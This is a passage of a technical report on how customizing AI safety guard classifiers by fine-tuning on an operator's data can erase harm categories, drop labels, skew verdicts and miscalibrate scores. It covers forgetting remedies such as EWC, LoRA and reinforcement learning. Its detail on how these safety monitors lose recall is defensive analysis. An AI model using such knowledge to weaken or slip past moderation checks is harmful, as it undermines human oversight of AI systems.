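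Granite Guardian's drop from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance, so something in the model changed. Hossain and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were 12.19 units apart in the released guard and 0.00 apart after fine-tuning. Two measures of similarity to the released guard's activations also fell from 1.00 to 0.00, and a score for how well the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts fell from 0.68 to 0.00.

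Exact zeros are suspicious after a short training run with a low learning rate. The same figures would appear if a numerical failure had replaced the activations with zeros, and a broken model would also produce ambiguous outputs. The published tables give one result per condition, with no repeat runs that could rule this out. The other two guards changed much less internally. Both scored 0.83 on the main similarity measure, where 1 means the arrangement of the prompts is unchanged.

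### A penalty on movement along safety directions

Hossain and colleagues propose a remedy that lets a guard learn the new task while discouraging changes to the activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Before training, they run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the released guard (with some repeats, since only 38 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones are distinct). At several layers they look for the 32 directions along which the activations vary most, after amplifying the difference between the two groups so that it dominates. They then add a penalty to the usual training loss:

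$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,\big\| F_\ell \odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell - h_\ell^{0}) \big\|^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a prompt's activation at layer $\ell$ in the guard being trained, and $h_\ell^0$ is its activation in the released guard. $U_\ell$ keeps only the change in activation along the 32 chosen directions, and $F_\ell$ weights each direction. The penalty doesn't apply to changes in any other direction. Its strength, λ, starts at 0.1. Every 20 steps, the method checks whether the task and the penalty are pushing the weights in opposite directions, and raises λ if they are.

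The method is called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, after Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. Its weights follow a simpler formula and are larger for directions in which the activations are larger.

With the penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75%, and the distance between harmful and harmless prompts recovered to 11.36. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below the released version's 9.2%, but its rate for physical harm rose from 0% to 10%. Hossain and colleagues attribute this rise to a lack of physical-harm prompts among the penalty's 80 prompts. If they are right, the penalty protects only against the kinds of harm its prompts represent.

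The recovery is encouraging, but it was measured with the same keyword search and judge as the damage, so the same doubts apply. If a numerical failure caused Granite Guardian's collapse, its recovery could mean only that the second run didn't fail. The tables also don't include ordinary fine-tuning with the same 80 labeled prompts mixed in. That would be much simpler for an operator, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the penalty itself contributes.

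### A label that disappeared

A smaller experiment is closer to what operators do. In *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* (2026), Jha fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 11,272 labelled examples derived from the training data for ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues' guard model for finance, healthcare and law. The LoRA adapter changed only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Jha tested the fine-tuned model on 2,275 items from ExpGuard's test set.

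| | Released guard | MLP-only adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| False-positive rate | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Labelled "safe" | 1,290 | 1,191 |
| Labelled "unsafe" | 863 | 1,084 |
| Labelled "controversial" | 122 | 0 |

The adapter improved the guard's recall. The customized guard caught 117 items that the released guard missed and missed 19 that the released guard caught, while the false-positive rate barely changed. But the customized guard never used the "controversial" label.

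Jha attributes the loss to the training data, which recorded safety as true or false. Every example therefore taught the guard to choose between two answers, and none rewarded it for keeping the third. MuVeraAI's *Where did Controversial go?* supports this with two more adapters trained on the same data. One changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and the other changed both the attention and MLP layers. Both also lost the label. The attention-only and MLP-only adapters changed entirely different layers, so the cause can't be a particular part of the network.

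Strict and loose modes differ only in how they treat the missing label. With Jha's adapter, a setting that switches between the modes, such as the one in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard*, would therefore have no effect, though it would still appear to work.

Losing the label would also affect strict and loose operators differently. The published counts add up only if Jha's recall figure treats "controversial" as flagged. Flags on this test would therefore rise by 10% for an operator in strict mode, from 985 to 1,084, and by 26% for one in loose mode, from 863 to 1,084. The operator in loose mode could restore the old behaviour only by changing the threshold or removing the adapter.

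The attention-only adapter had the highest recall of the three, yet MuVeraAI calls it the worst model. Its false-positive rate was nearly double the released guard's, so much of the extra recall came from flagging more traffic overall. An operator can flag more traffic without training, by lowering the threshold. At the invented bank, raising the false-positive rate from 8.5% to nearly 17% would mean roughly 80,000 more false alarms a month.

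All of these figures come from a test set made for the same project as the training data. They show that an adapter can improve recall in its own domain while breaking part of the output. The test does not measure recall on unrelated harms, which could have risen or fallen.

### Training that leaves only one verdict

Losing one of the two main labels is worse than losing a third label. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* with a model that judges images against a written policy. They wrote five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that takes images and text, on one policy at a time, then tested it on all five with 62 pairs of nearly identical images.

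The researchers compared two ways of training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct answer and makes that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards those with the right verdict. The table gives accuracy for L1, where every image is safe, and F1 for the other policies.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
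| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Supervised training on L1 produced a model that labeled every image safe. Every label in its training data was "safe", so always giving that answer fit the data perfectly. The model caught no harmful images under any of the other policies, so its recall and F1 were both zero.

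Reinforcement learning on the same policy avoided the collapse, but the model barely learned the policy, and accuracy on L1 rose only from 47.5% to 50%. The model seems to have kept its old behaviour mostly because it learned so little. On L5, where 59% of the images were unsafe, supervised training gained 14 points and reinforcement learning gained 2.5.

Supervised training on L5 lowered performance on L1 by 7 points and on L2 by 1, and slightly improved it on L3 and L4. Differences of a few points mean little with so few images. Piao and colleagues conclude that training on extreme policies badly damages performance on the others, but for L5 that is an overstatement. The larger danger seems to be a training set whose examples all have the same verdict, whatever policy produced it, and the bank's raw traffic is close to that.

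A second comparison in the same study is more favourable to reinforcement learning. Other researchers had trained QwenGuard-7B, an image guard, on the LlavaGuard dataset with supervised learning. Piao and colleagues trained their own model on the same data with reinforcement learning. QwenGuard scored higher on LlavaGuard's own test, 84.6 against 71.8, but much lower on UnsafeBench, a test from a different source, 43.6 against 62.4. Here the reinforcement-trained model clearly improved with training, from 57.1 on LlavaGuard and 41.7 on UnsafeBench. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because different teams built the two models and their training methods may differ in other ways.

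Supervised training can also make a text guard too strict. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), heavy supervised training made a guard flag harmless inputs more often, so its developers added a stage of reinforcement learning to correct this. The examples for that stage also had to be chosen well, because when the harmless ones resembled those from the supervised stage, the guard earned nearly perfect rewards in training but became less accurate on harmless test inputs.

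A fine-tuned guard can also lean toward one verdict on just one kind of message. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. After three passes over the training data, recall on 8,002 held-out examples rose from 13.6% to 92.9%, with an overall false-positive rate of 4.7%. But the guard had learned to treat Wikipedia text itself as a sign of attack, so its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%.

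This shortcut contributed to the later gains in recall. Between the first and third passes, recall on attacks hidden in Wikipedia text rose from 33% to 76% for one type of attack and from 25% to 80% for another. Across all sources, recall had already reached 87.6% after the first pass, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. An operator who looked only at recall would have kept training. The bank could make the same mistake if most of the harmful messages it labels come from its trading desk, because the guard might learn to treat traders' vocabulary as a sign of harm.

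### Labelled requests, retested on outside data

Karne's training experiments are the best evidence on recall outside the training data. Karne added LoRA weights to a released guard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and trained them for one pass on labelled examples in the guard's own format. The examples were 1,350 ordinary harmless prompts from real chats and 450 harmful requests, repeated to match the number of harmless prompts. Each result is an average over three training runs.

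After training, Karne reset each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. Without this reset, recall could change even if the guard ranked messages exactly as before, because fine-tuning can shift all the scores up or down.

Karne tested the guards on 105 new harmful requests, phrased indirectly, that a chat model had answered. The outside tests were 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources, including three sets of adversarial or real user prompts and five that use persuasion, such as an appeal to authority. A separate test, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a running Python program.

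| Qwen3Guard 8B | Recall, new requests | Recall, 24 outside sets | Recall, adversarial sets | Recall, persuasion sets | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 23.8% | 44.2% | 68.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.2% | 46.1% | 56.5% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Fine-tuned with added lookalikes | 3.5% | 33.4% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Plain fine-tuning improved recall on the new requests by 18 points. Average recall on the outside sets hardly changed, and the uncertainty intervals for the two guards overlap. But recall on the adversarial sets fell by 12 points, and gains on the other outside sets offset that loss.

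In the third row, Karne tried to reduce false alarms by adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, from a public collection called OR-Bench. Many operators would do something similar, since complaints about wrongly blocked messages are an obvious source of training data. XSTest false positives fell by only 4 points, while average outside recall fell to 33.4% and the guard caught nothing in the persuasion sets. Karne's explanation is that the added prompts approach sensitive subjects indirectly, as many real attacks do, so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe.

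Fine-tuning can also raise outside recall. When Karne's training set included direct and indirect versions of both the harmful and the harmless requests, average outside recall rose to 55.3%. Adding the OR-Bench prompts to this mix lowered it to 44.1%, almost the same as the released guard's. Training on the same 450 harmful requests could therefore raise or lower outside recall, depending on the other examples and how Karne phrased them.

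Recall also depends on the ordinary harmless examples in the training data. In one variation, every harmless training example contained an alarming word, and the guard then gave 7–11% of ordinary prompts a score near 1. To keep false positives at 1%, Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, and average outside recall fell to 18%. In an earlier version, the ordinary harmless prompts came from a different chat dataset than the one used to set the threshold. Thresholds again rose above 0.99, and the guard with plain fine-tuning did worse than the released one. If an operator holds the false-positive rate constant, poorly chosen harmless examples may therefore cause the guard to miss more harmful prompts.

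Plain fine-tuning had a similar effect on Llama Guard 3. Its average outside recall rose from 30.2% to 36.3%, but its XSTest false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 37.3%.

With its threshold lowered to flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, the untouched Qwen3Guard caught 45% of the new requests and 53% of the outside sets, and it flagged 1.6% of XSTest. All three figures are better than those of the plainly fine-tuned guard at 1%. But the lower threshold also doubles false alarms on ordinary messages, which would add about 10,000 a month at the bank.

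### Four kinds of failure

These results fall into four groups: lost task format, a lost label, one-sided verdicts and lost harm categories. The evidence is much stronger for some groups than for others.

A guard loses its task format when it stops producing usable verdicts. Granite Guardian may be an example, if its ambiguous outputs were ordinary chat or nonsense rather than the result of a numerical failure. QwenGuard has the opposite problem of giving safety verdicts when asked for something else. When Piao and colleagues asked it how many cars were approaching in a picture and told it to reply with a single letter, it returned a safety assessment. Training can clearly overwrite the way a model responds, but there is only weak evidence that normal customization does this to guards. Labelled examples in the guard's own format should mostly prevent it, and outputs that a program can't read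 are easy to notice.

The finding that the guard lost a label is the best supported. Jha counted the labels directly, all three adapters gave the same result, and the training data contained only two labels, which offers a simple explanation. The evidence covers only one small guard and one dataset, but a larger guard would probably also stop using a label that never appears in thousands of training examples.

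The evidence for one-sided verdicts is also strong, and it is more varied, covering image and text guards, errors in both directions, and work by several research groups. In the clearest cases, some feature of the training data appeared mostly or entirely under one label. This was true of every image in Piao and colleagues' data, apparently of Wikipedia text in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, and of indirect phrasing in Karne's data. Balancing the number of harmful and harmless examples doesn't prevent this, since Karne's training sets were all balanced.

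Losing the ability to detect some categories of harm would be the most serious failure for an operator, but it has the least direct evidence. Hossain and colleagues report results by category, but they use very few prompts and a doubtful measure. Karne's 450 harmful requests cover a wide range of harms, whereas the bank's would mostly concern fraud. Of Karne's 24 outside sets, 21 are versions of one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, that differ in phrasing, language or encoding, so their average reflects how a model handles unfamiliar wording more than how it handles unfamiliar subjects.

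Other experiments give mixed hints. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) compared two ways of adding a new domain to a guard. Training a separate expert model while leaving the existing ones frozen preserved performance on detailed harm categories better than fine-tuning a single guard on one domain after another, which suggests that repeated fine-tuning erodes performance on those categories. But *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated one guard on ten types of attack in sequence and found that it retained what it had learned about the earlier ones. The guard had recently trained on those attacks, however, so this was an easier test than retaining harms found only in the original developer's data.

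Keeping the original data in the training set appears to limit the risk. *UniGuard* (2026) added examples from PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of policy violations, to the full training set of a 0.6-billion-parameter guard. The guard's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, and its scores on two others improved slightly. *Fence* (2026), a method for building small guards from an operator's logs, also includes general data. Half of its 500 unsafe examples for detecting prompt injection are specific to the operator's use, and half are general attacks, so that the guard still meets basic expectations.

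None of these experiments fine-tuned a released guard on one operator's labelled traffic and then measured recall separately for each category missing from that traffic. The drop from 90% to 50% on rare harms in the invented bank example is therefore plausible but untested.

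## Why does training on local data erase earlier skills?

A guard trained on its operator's traffic will probably get worse at detecting harms that the traffic lacks, because neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on new data alone. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard explanation: many skills share the same weights, and training on a new task changes weights that the old tasks need.

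### A guard with two weights

A toy guard shows how this happens. It checks each message for violent words ($x_1$ is 1 if there are any, otherwise 0) and financial words ($x_2$, likewise), and computes

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 2, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The guard flags a message if the score *s* is at least 0.5. The released guard has $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0$, so financial words don't affect the score. A threat to shoot the bank manager scores 0.73, and so does "Your overdraft fees are killing me", which is a false alarm. A message with neither kind of word scores 0.12.

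The bank trains the guard on complaints like this one, labelled safe. Its data contains no threats. The loss for a safe message is −log(1 − *s*), and its slope for each weight is *s* times the feature. Both features are 1 in the complaint, so both weights fall by the same amount. With a learning rate (the multiplier on each update) of 1, training goes like this:

| Training steps | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Complaint's score | Threat's score |
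|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2.27 | −0.73 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 | −1.12 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

After one training step, the guard classifies both messages correctly. Training continues because the loss on the complaint is still above zero. From the second step on, the guard misses the threat. The bank's own data lets it measure only the complaint's score, which improves at every step.

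Weights of 3 and −3 would also give the complaint a score of 0.12, but would leave the threat at 0.73. Both solutions have the same loss on the bank's data. Training reaches the worse one because it splits the change between both weights, and the data contains no threats that would push $w_1$ back up.

A safety classifier has many weights, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this makes it likely that some good solution to the new task lies close to the solution for the old task. But the loss in ordinary training has no term that favours this nearby solution.

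### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues add such a term. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the new data. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight *i*, and $\theta_i^0$ is its value before the new training. The squared difference pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the pull grows as the weight moves further away. $F_i$ sets the strength of the pull on each weight, and λ sets how much the old skills matter overall.

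$F_i$ estimates how much the model's predictions on old data would change if weight *i* moved slightly. It is the average squared slope of a label's log-probability over old inputs and the labels the model itself predicts for them. If the toy guard's old data consists of threats, *F* is *s*(1 − *s*), or 0.20, for $w_1$ and zero for $w_2$. With λ = 5, the same four training steps give weights of 2.70 and −1.79. The threat then scores 0.67 and the complaint 0.25, so the guard classifies both correctly.

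Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved those tasks better but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones. With EWC, it retained the earlier tasks and learned the new ones. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) trained a network on five small image tasks in sequence. Final average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with it. When EWC used common shortcuts for calculating *F*, accuracy was 83.3–83.8%.

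The approximation treats each weight separately, which can make it badly wrong. If the toy guard's old data included a harmful message with both kinds of word, its score would depend on the sum of the two weights. Lowering both weights equally would do about twice the damage the penalty accounts for. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would do no damage, but the penalty would still discourage it.

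*F* also shrinks towards zero when the model is confidently right, as Liu and Chang (2026) show in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. If $w_1$ were 8 instead of 3, the threat would score 0.998 and *F* would be about 80 times smaller. Some weakening of the penalty for changing weights is reasonable, because a more confident guard can change further before it fails. But the penalty's weight stays just as low after that margin is used up. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the logits when they calculate *F*, which restored the protection and improved results in their tests. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a more general correction and warns that different programs calculate different quantities under the name "Fisher".

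Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested a network trained on a single Atari game by adding noise to its weights only in directions that, according to *F*, had no effect. The score should not have changed, but it fell as much as when they added noise in directions that were merely less important according to *F*. They concluded that the method underestimates how much some weights matter.

The larger obstacle for an operator is that computing *F* requires old data, which the developer may not have published. The operator can substitute its own examples, but the classifier's ability to detect a harm missing from them gets little protection unless it depends on the same weights as detecting the harms they cover.

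### Feature distortion

A classifier's lower layers turn an input into features, and its last layer, the head, turns those features into a classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that training the lower layers and the head at the same time can damage good features.

Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained network already computes the feature $x_1 + x_2$. The head only has to multiply it by 2, but $x_2$ is always zero in the new training data. Training the head alone finds the multiplier 2, which is also right for $x_2$. Full fine-tuning changes the head and the feature together. If the head starts at zero and the steps are very small, training ends with a head of 1.25 and a feature of $1.60x_1 + x_2$. The output is still right for $x_1$, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2,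 but the multiplier for $x_2$ is 1.25 instead of 2.

Full fine-tuning distorts a model's features because it changes them only in directions that the new data covers, while the head (the final classification layer) changes for every input. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on images from the same source as the training data, and training the head alone reached 83%. On images from a different source, full fine-tuning fell to 59%, while training the head alone reached 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network was more accurate than either method on both kinds of image.

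This applies only partly to guards. A released guard already has a trained head, so fine-tuning it resembles the second stage of the head-first method, in which Kumar and colleagues found that features moved 10 to 100 times less. An operator that attaches an untrained head, perhaps to add its own harm categories, would lose this advantage.

### What LoRA protects

LoRA can still cause forgetting even though it freezes the original weights, because the weights it adds can change any verdict. It limits how many independent directions each layer's update can have (its rank), but training can still choose those directions. The toy guard's damaging update moves both weights along a single line, so even a rank limit of one, the strictest possible, would allow it.

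Early evidence favoured LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, then tested it on common-sense and science questions. After training on programming instructions, accuracy on those questions was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64, though LoRA also learned less programming. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less, but when trained on mathematics it forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods learned the new task equally well, though this is not guaranteed.

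*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) suggests that much of LoRA's advantage came from the choice of learning rate. Liu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for both methods. With GPT-2, for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much. Llama 2 7B gave a similar result. This required fine-tuning with the same optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) as the original training. Biderman and colleagues had used only the learning rate that taught each method the new task best, and when Liu and colleagues did the same, they reproduced the earlier result. An operator can still remove a LoRA adapter if something goes wrong, which is a good reason to use one, but the adapter may not preserve the guard's old skills.

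### Is reinforcement learning safer?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and also tested a robotics task. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability.

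They explain this by how far the model's answers move from its original ones. They measure this shift with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as they diverge. Measured on the new task alone, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language models and 96% in a small image experiment.

The image experiment shows why the training method affects forgetting. The network had to output any even digit for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. Each picture therefore had several correct outputs, and reinforcement learning converged on those the network was already likely to produce. Supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct outputs caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but supervised training on the correct outputs closest to the network's original behaviour caused even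 less.

A guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't have this freedom, because each message has one correct label. The toy guard shows that the KL measure can fail in this case. Its two solutions, one with weights of 1.5 and −1.5 and the other with 3 and −3, give the complaint the same score and so have the same KL divergence on the new task, but only one still catches the threat. Reinforcement learning may help more with guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict, since many explanations can lead to the same correct label.

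The general result is also disputed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only moderate, at 0.52. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) reported that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from the settings used for supervised training. When a 7-billion-parameter model was taught to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1.0 percentage points but preserved 9.3 points on earlier skills. On science questions, choosing the settings by new-task accuracy alone raised that accuracy by 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 points on earlier skills.

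Even with gentler settings, supervised training on bar-exam questions lowered scores on earlier skills by 9.9 points at its best balance between learning and forgetting. A method that trains on the model's own answers lowered them by 5.4 points, and the model learned slightly more.

Joshi and colleagues don't explain why the settings matter so much. The reason isn't clear from the toy guard either, because a lower learning rate would only make it follow the same path more slowly. They also found that training for fewer passes wouldn't prevent the damage, because severe forgetting started early. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones, so an operator could not spot the problem in its training logs.

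### Are the skills really gone?

"Erase" may be too strong a word for some of these losses. A 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues, as summarised in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), concluded that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it has been given, rather than removing its ability to do the old one. Joshi and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Most of the losses they found were in tests that required writing, such as producing code or a refusal, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions was fairly stable.

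That is mildly encouraging for guards, whose verdicts resemble multiple-choice answers. The toy guard also still scores the threat above the complaint after four steps (0.38 against 0.12), so a threshold of 0.3 would separate them again. But changing the threshold can't repair every loss. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard and reset its threshold, recall on adversarial prompts was still 12 points lower.

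### Do smaller guards forget more?

Most guards are small, so it would be useful to know whether small models forget more. In 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger models forgot less. Later results conflict:

- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) supports the earlier finding. A model with 0.6 billion parameters forgot less than one with 0.2 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion.
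- *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite over a wider range of sizes. Its explanation is that larger models may forget less when they continue training on very large datasets, but not during ordinary fine-tuning.
- *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship for most skills, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources.

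Learning rates may explain some of the disagreement, since a rate that works for a model of one size can damage a model of another size. Joshi and colleagues repeated their tests on a model with 14 billion parameters and reached the same main conclusions as with the 7-billion-parameter model.

The smallest guards may still be more prone to forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a small model trained on a lot of data may have no spare capacity, so it can learn something new only by overwriting something old. This seems plausible for a guard with 0.1 billion parameters, but none of these comparisons tested guards. An operator has little basis for choosing a larger guard to reduce forgetting.

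### Harmless data and refusals in chat models

Forgetting also weakens a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of their test prompts. Further training raised that share to 32.3% when the data was Alpaca's everyday instructions and to 29.7% when it was summaries of chat messages.

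Training on 100 Alpaca examples that asked for lists raised the rate to 69.7%, slightly more than the 64.0% reached by training on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Filtering harmful content out of the new data therefore doesn't prevent the damage.

Hsiung and colleagues argue that refusals are more fragile when the original safety data resembles the new data. They trained one version of a model on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the new task and another on the 5,000 least similar. After further training on Alpaca, the first version gave harmful answers to 44.7% of prompts and the second to 39.7%. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on chat summaries. At that size, however, versions with similar safety data were already about 6 points worse on average before the new training, so forgetting explains only part of the gap. When the 7-billion-parameter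 model was trained on harmful answers, the version with similar safety data did slightly better.

The effect of similarity makes sense if similar inputs use the same weights. In the toy guard, training on the complaint damages detection of threats because both contain violent words. A harmless message without violent words would not change $w_1$. For a classifier, though, similarity is mainly harmful when the labels differ, since training on more threats labelled harmful would have strengthened $w_1$. This fits Karne's result that training on harmless prompts resembling harmful ones greatly reduced recall on outside tests.

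The chat-model percentages don't apply to guards. Alpaca trains a chat model to comply with whatever the user asks, which is the opposite of refusing. Labelled messages continue to train a guard on its own task, and if some of them are harmful, they also continue to train it to answer "unsafe". The closest equivalent for a guard would be training on traffic labelled almost entirely "safe".

### Are guards more fragile than chat models?

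Hossain and colleagues think training on local data erases a safety classifier's earlier skills because these classifiers concentrate safety information in a few internal directions, while a chat model's safety training is more spread out.

Their main evidence is the direction in which the guards' activations moved during fine-tuning. The 32 directions they had chosen as safety-related accounted for 77% of the movement in Granite Guardian, 65% in WildGuard and 51% in Llama Guard 3. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 represent each token with 4,096 numbers, so a change in a random direction would have only about 9% of its length in any 32 directions. Refusal rates changed in the same order, falling most in Granite Guardian and not at all in Llama Guard 3.

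This is weak support because it shows where the activations moved, not how concentrated the safety information was beforehand. The researchers also chose directions in which the activations already varied a lot, where almost any training might move them. They would need to compare these with equally variable directions unrelated to safety, and to measure chat models the same way.

Granite Guardian's 77% may reflect a numerical failure rather than damage from training. The other figures suggest that such a failure set its activations to zero. If so, the "movement" is just the original activation with its sign reversed, and the percentage shows only how much of that activation lay in the 32 directions. WildGuard doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. Its refusal rate fell sharply, but its score for the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Hossain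 and colleagues attribute WildGuard's losses to the later step that turns activations into a decision.

Karne's experiments also count against the idea that guards are especially brittle under normal customization. After training on labelled messages, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 both kept or improved their average recall on outside tests, although recall fell on some of them. Concentration could even help, because a few directions are easier to protect than many and training on unrelated messages might not change them. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to measure concentration in several guards of similar size before training, fine-tune them all on the same labelled messages, and check whether the most concentrated ones lose the most recall.

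## Do the scores still mean the same thing after customization?

Customization usually changes what a guard's scores mean, and it can do so even when it improves the guard's verdicts. A message that the released guard scored at 0.7 might get 0.4 or 0.95 from the customized one, so the operator's old threshold no longer works as intended. Setting a new threshold fixes this if the whole scale has shifted, but not if the scores have become worse at separating harmful messages from harmless ones.

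### Measuring calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far scores are from frequencies. The operator sorts labelled messages into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of messages that are harmful. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar{s}_m - h_m\big|$$

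Here $n_m$ is the number of messages in bin *m*, *N* is the total, $\bar{s}_m$ is the bin's average score and $h_m$ is the share that are harmful. Suppose the bank's released guard, in the month when it flagged 10,890 messages, gave these scores:

| Score | Messages | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–0.1 | 989,110 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
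| 0.5–0.9 | 8,000 | 0.70 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.675 |
| 0.9–1 | 2,890 | 0.95 | 700 | 0.242 | 0.708 |

The weighted average, or ECE, is only 0.0093, less than one percentage point, because low-scoring messages make up 99% of the traffic and therefore get 99% of the weight. The scores are far too high for flagged messages, which average 0.77 even though only 8% of them are harmful. A guard that gave every message a score of 0.001 would have an ECE of zero, even though it would be useless for finding harmful messages.

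The ECE has two versions. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares scores with the share of positive items, as above. Most studies of guards compare the model's confidence in its chosen label with its accuracy. In that version, a score of 0.002 counts as 99.8% confidence in "safe" and shares a bin with a score of 0.95. In the bank's table, slight underconfidence on 989,110 messages almost cancels severe overconfidence on 2,890, and the ECE falls to 0.0056. An operator can avoid both problems by calculating the gap for flagged messages alone. For the bank, that gap is 68 percentage points.

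According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Wallace and Dahabreh showed in 2012 and 2014 that scores for a rare class can be too low even when overall calibration looks good. They proposed measuring calibration error separately for each class.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration error separately on harmful and harmless items for language models acting as moderators, using test sets that were about half harmful. Of the five general-purpose models it ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall expected calibration error (12.7%) but missed the largest share of harmful items (54%). Its error was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones. Some error within each class is unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated guard gives some harmful items low scores. Separating the classes is still useful because a low overall error can hide many missed harms.

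### A shifted scale or a lost ranking

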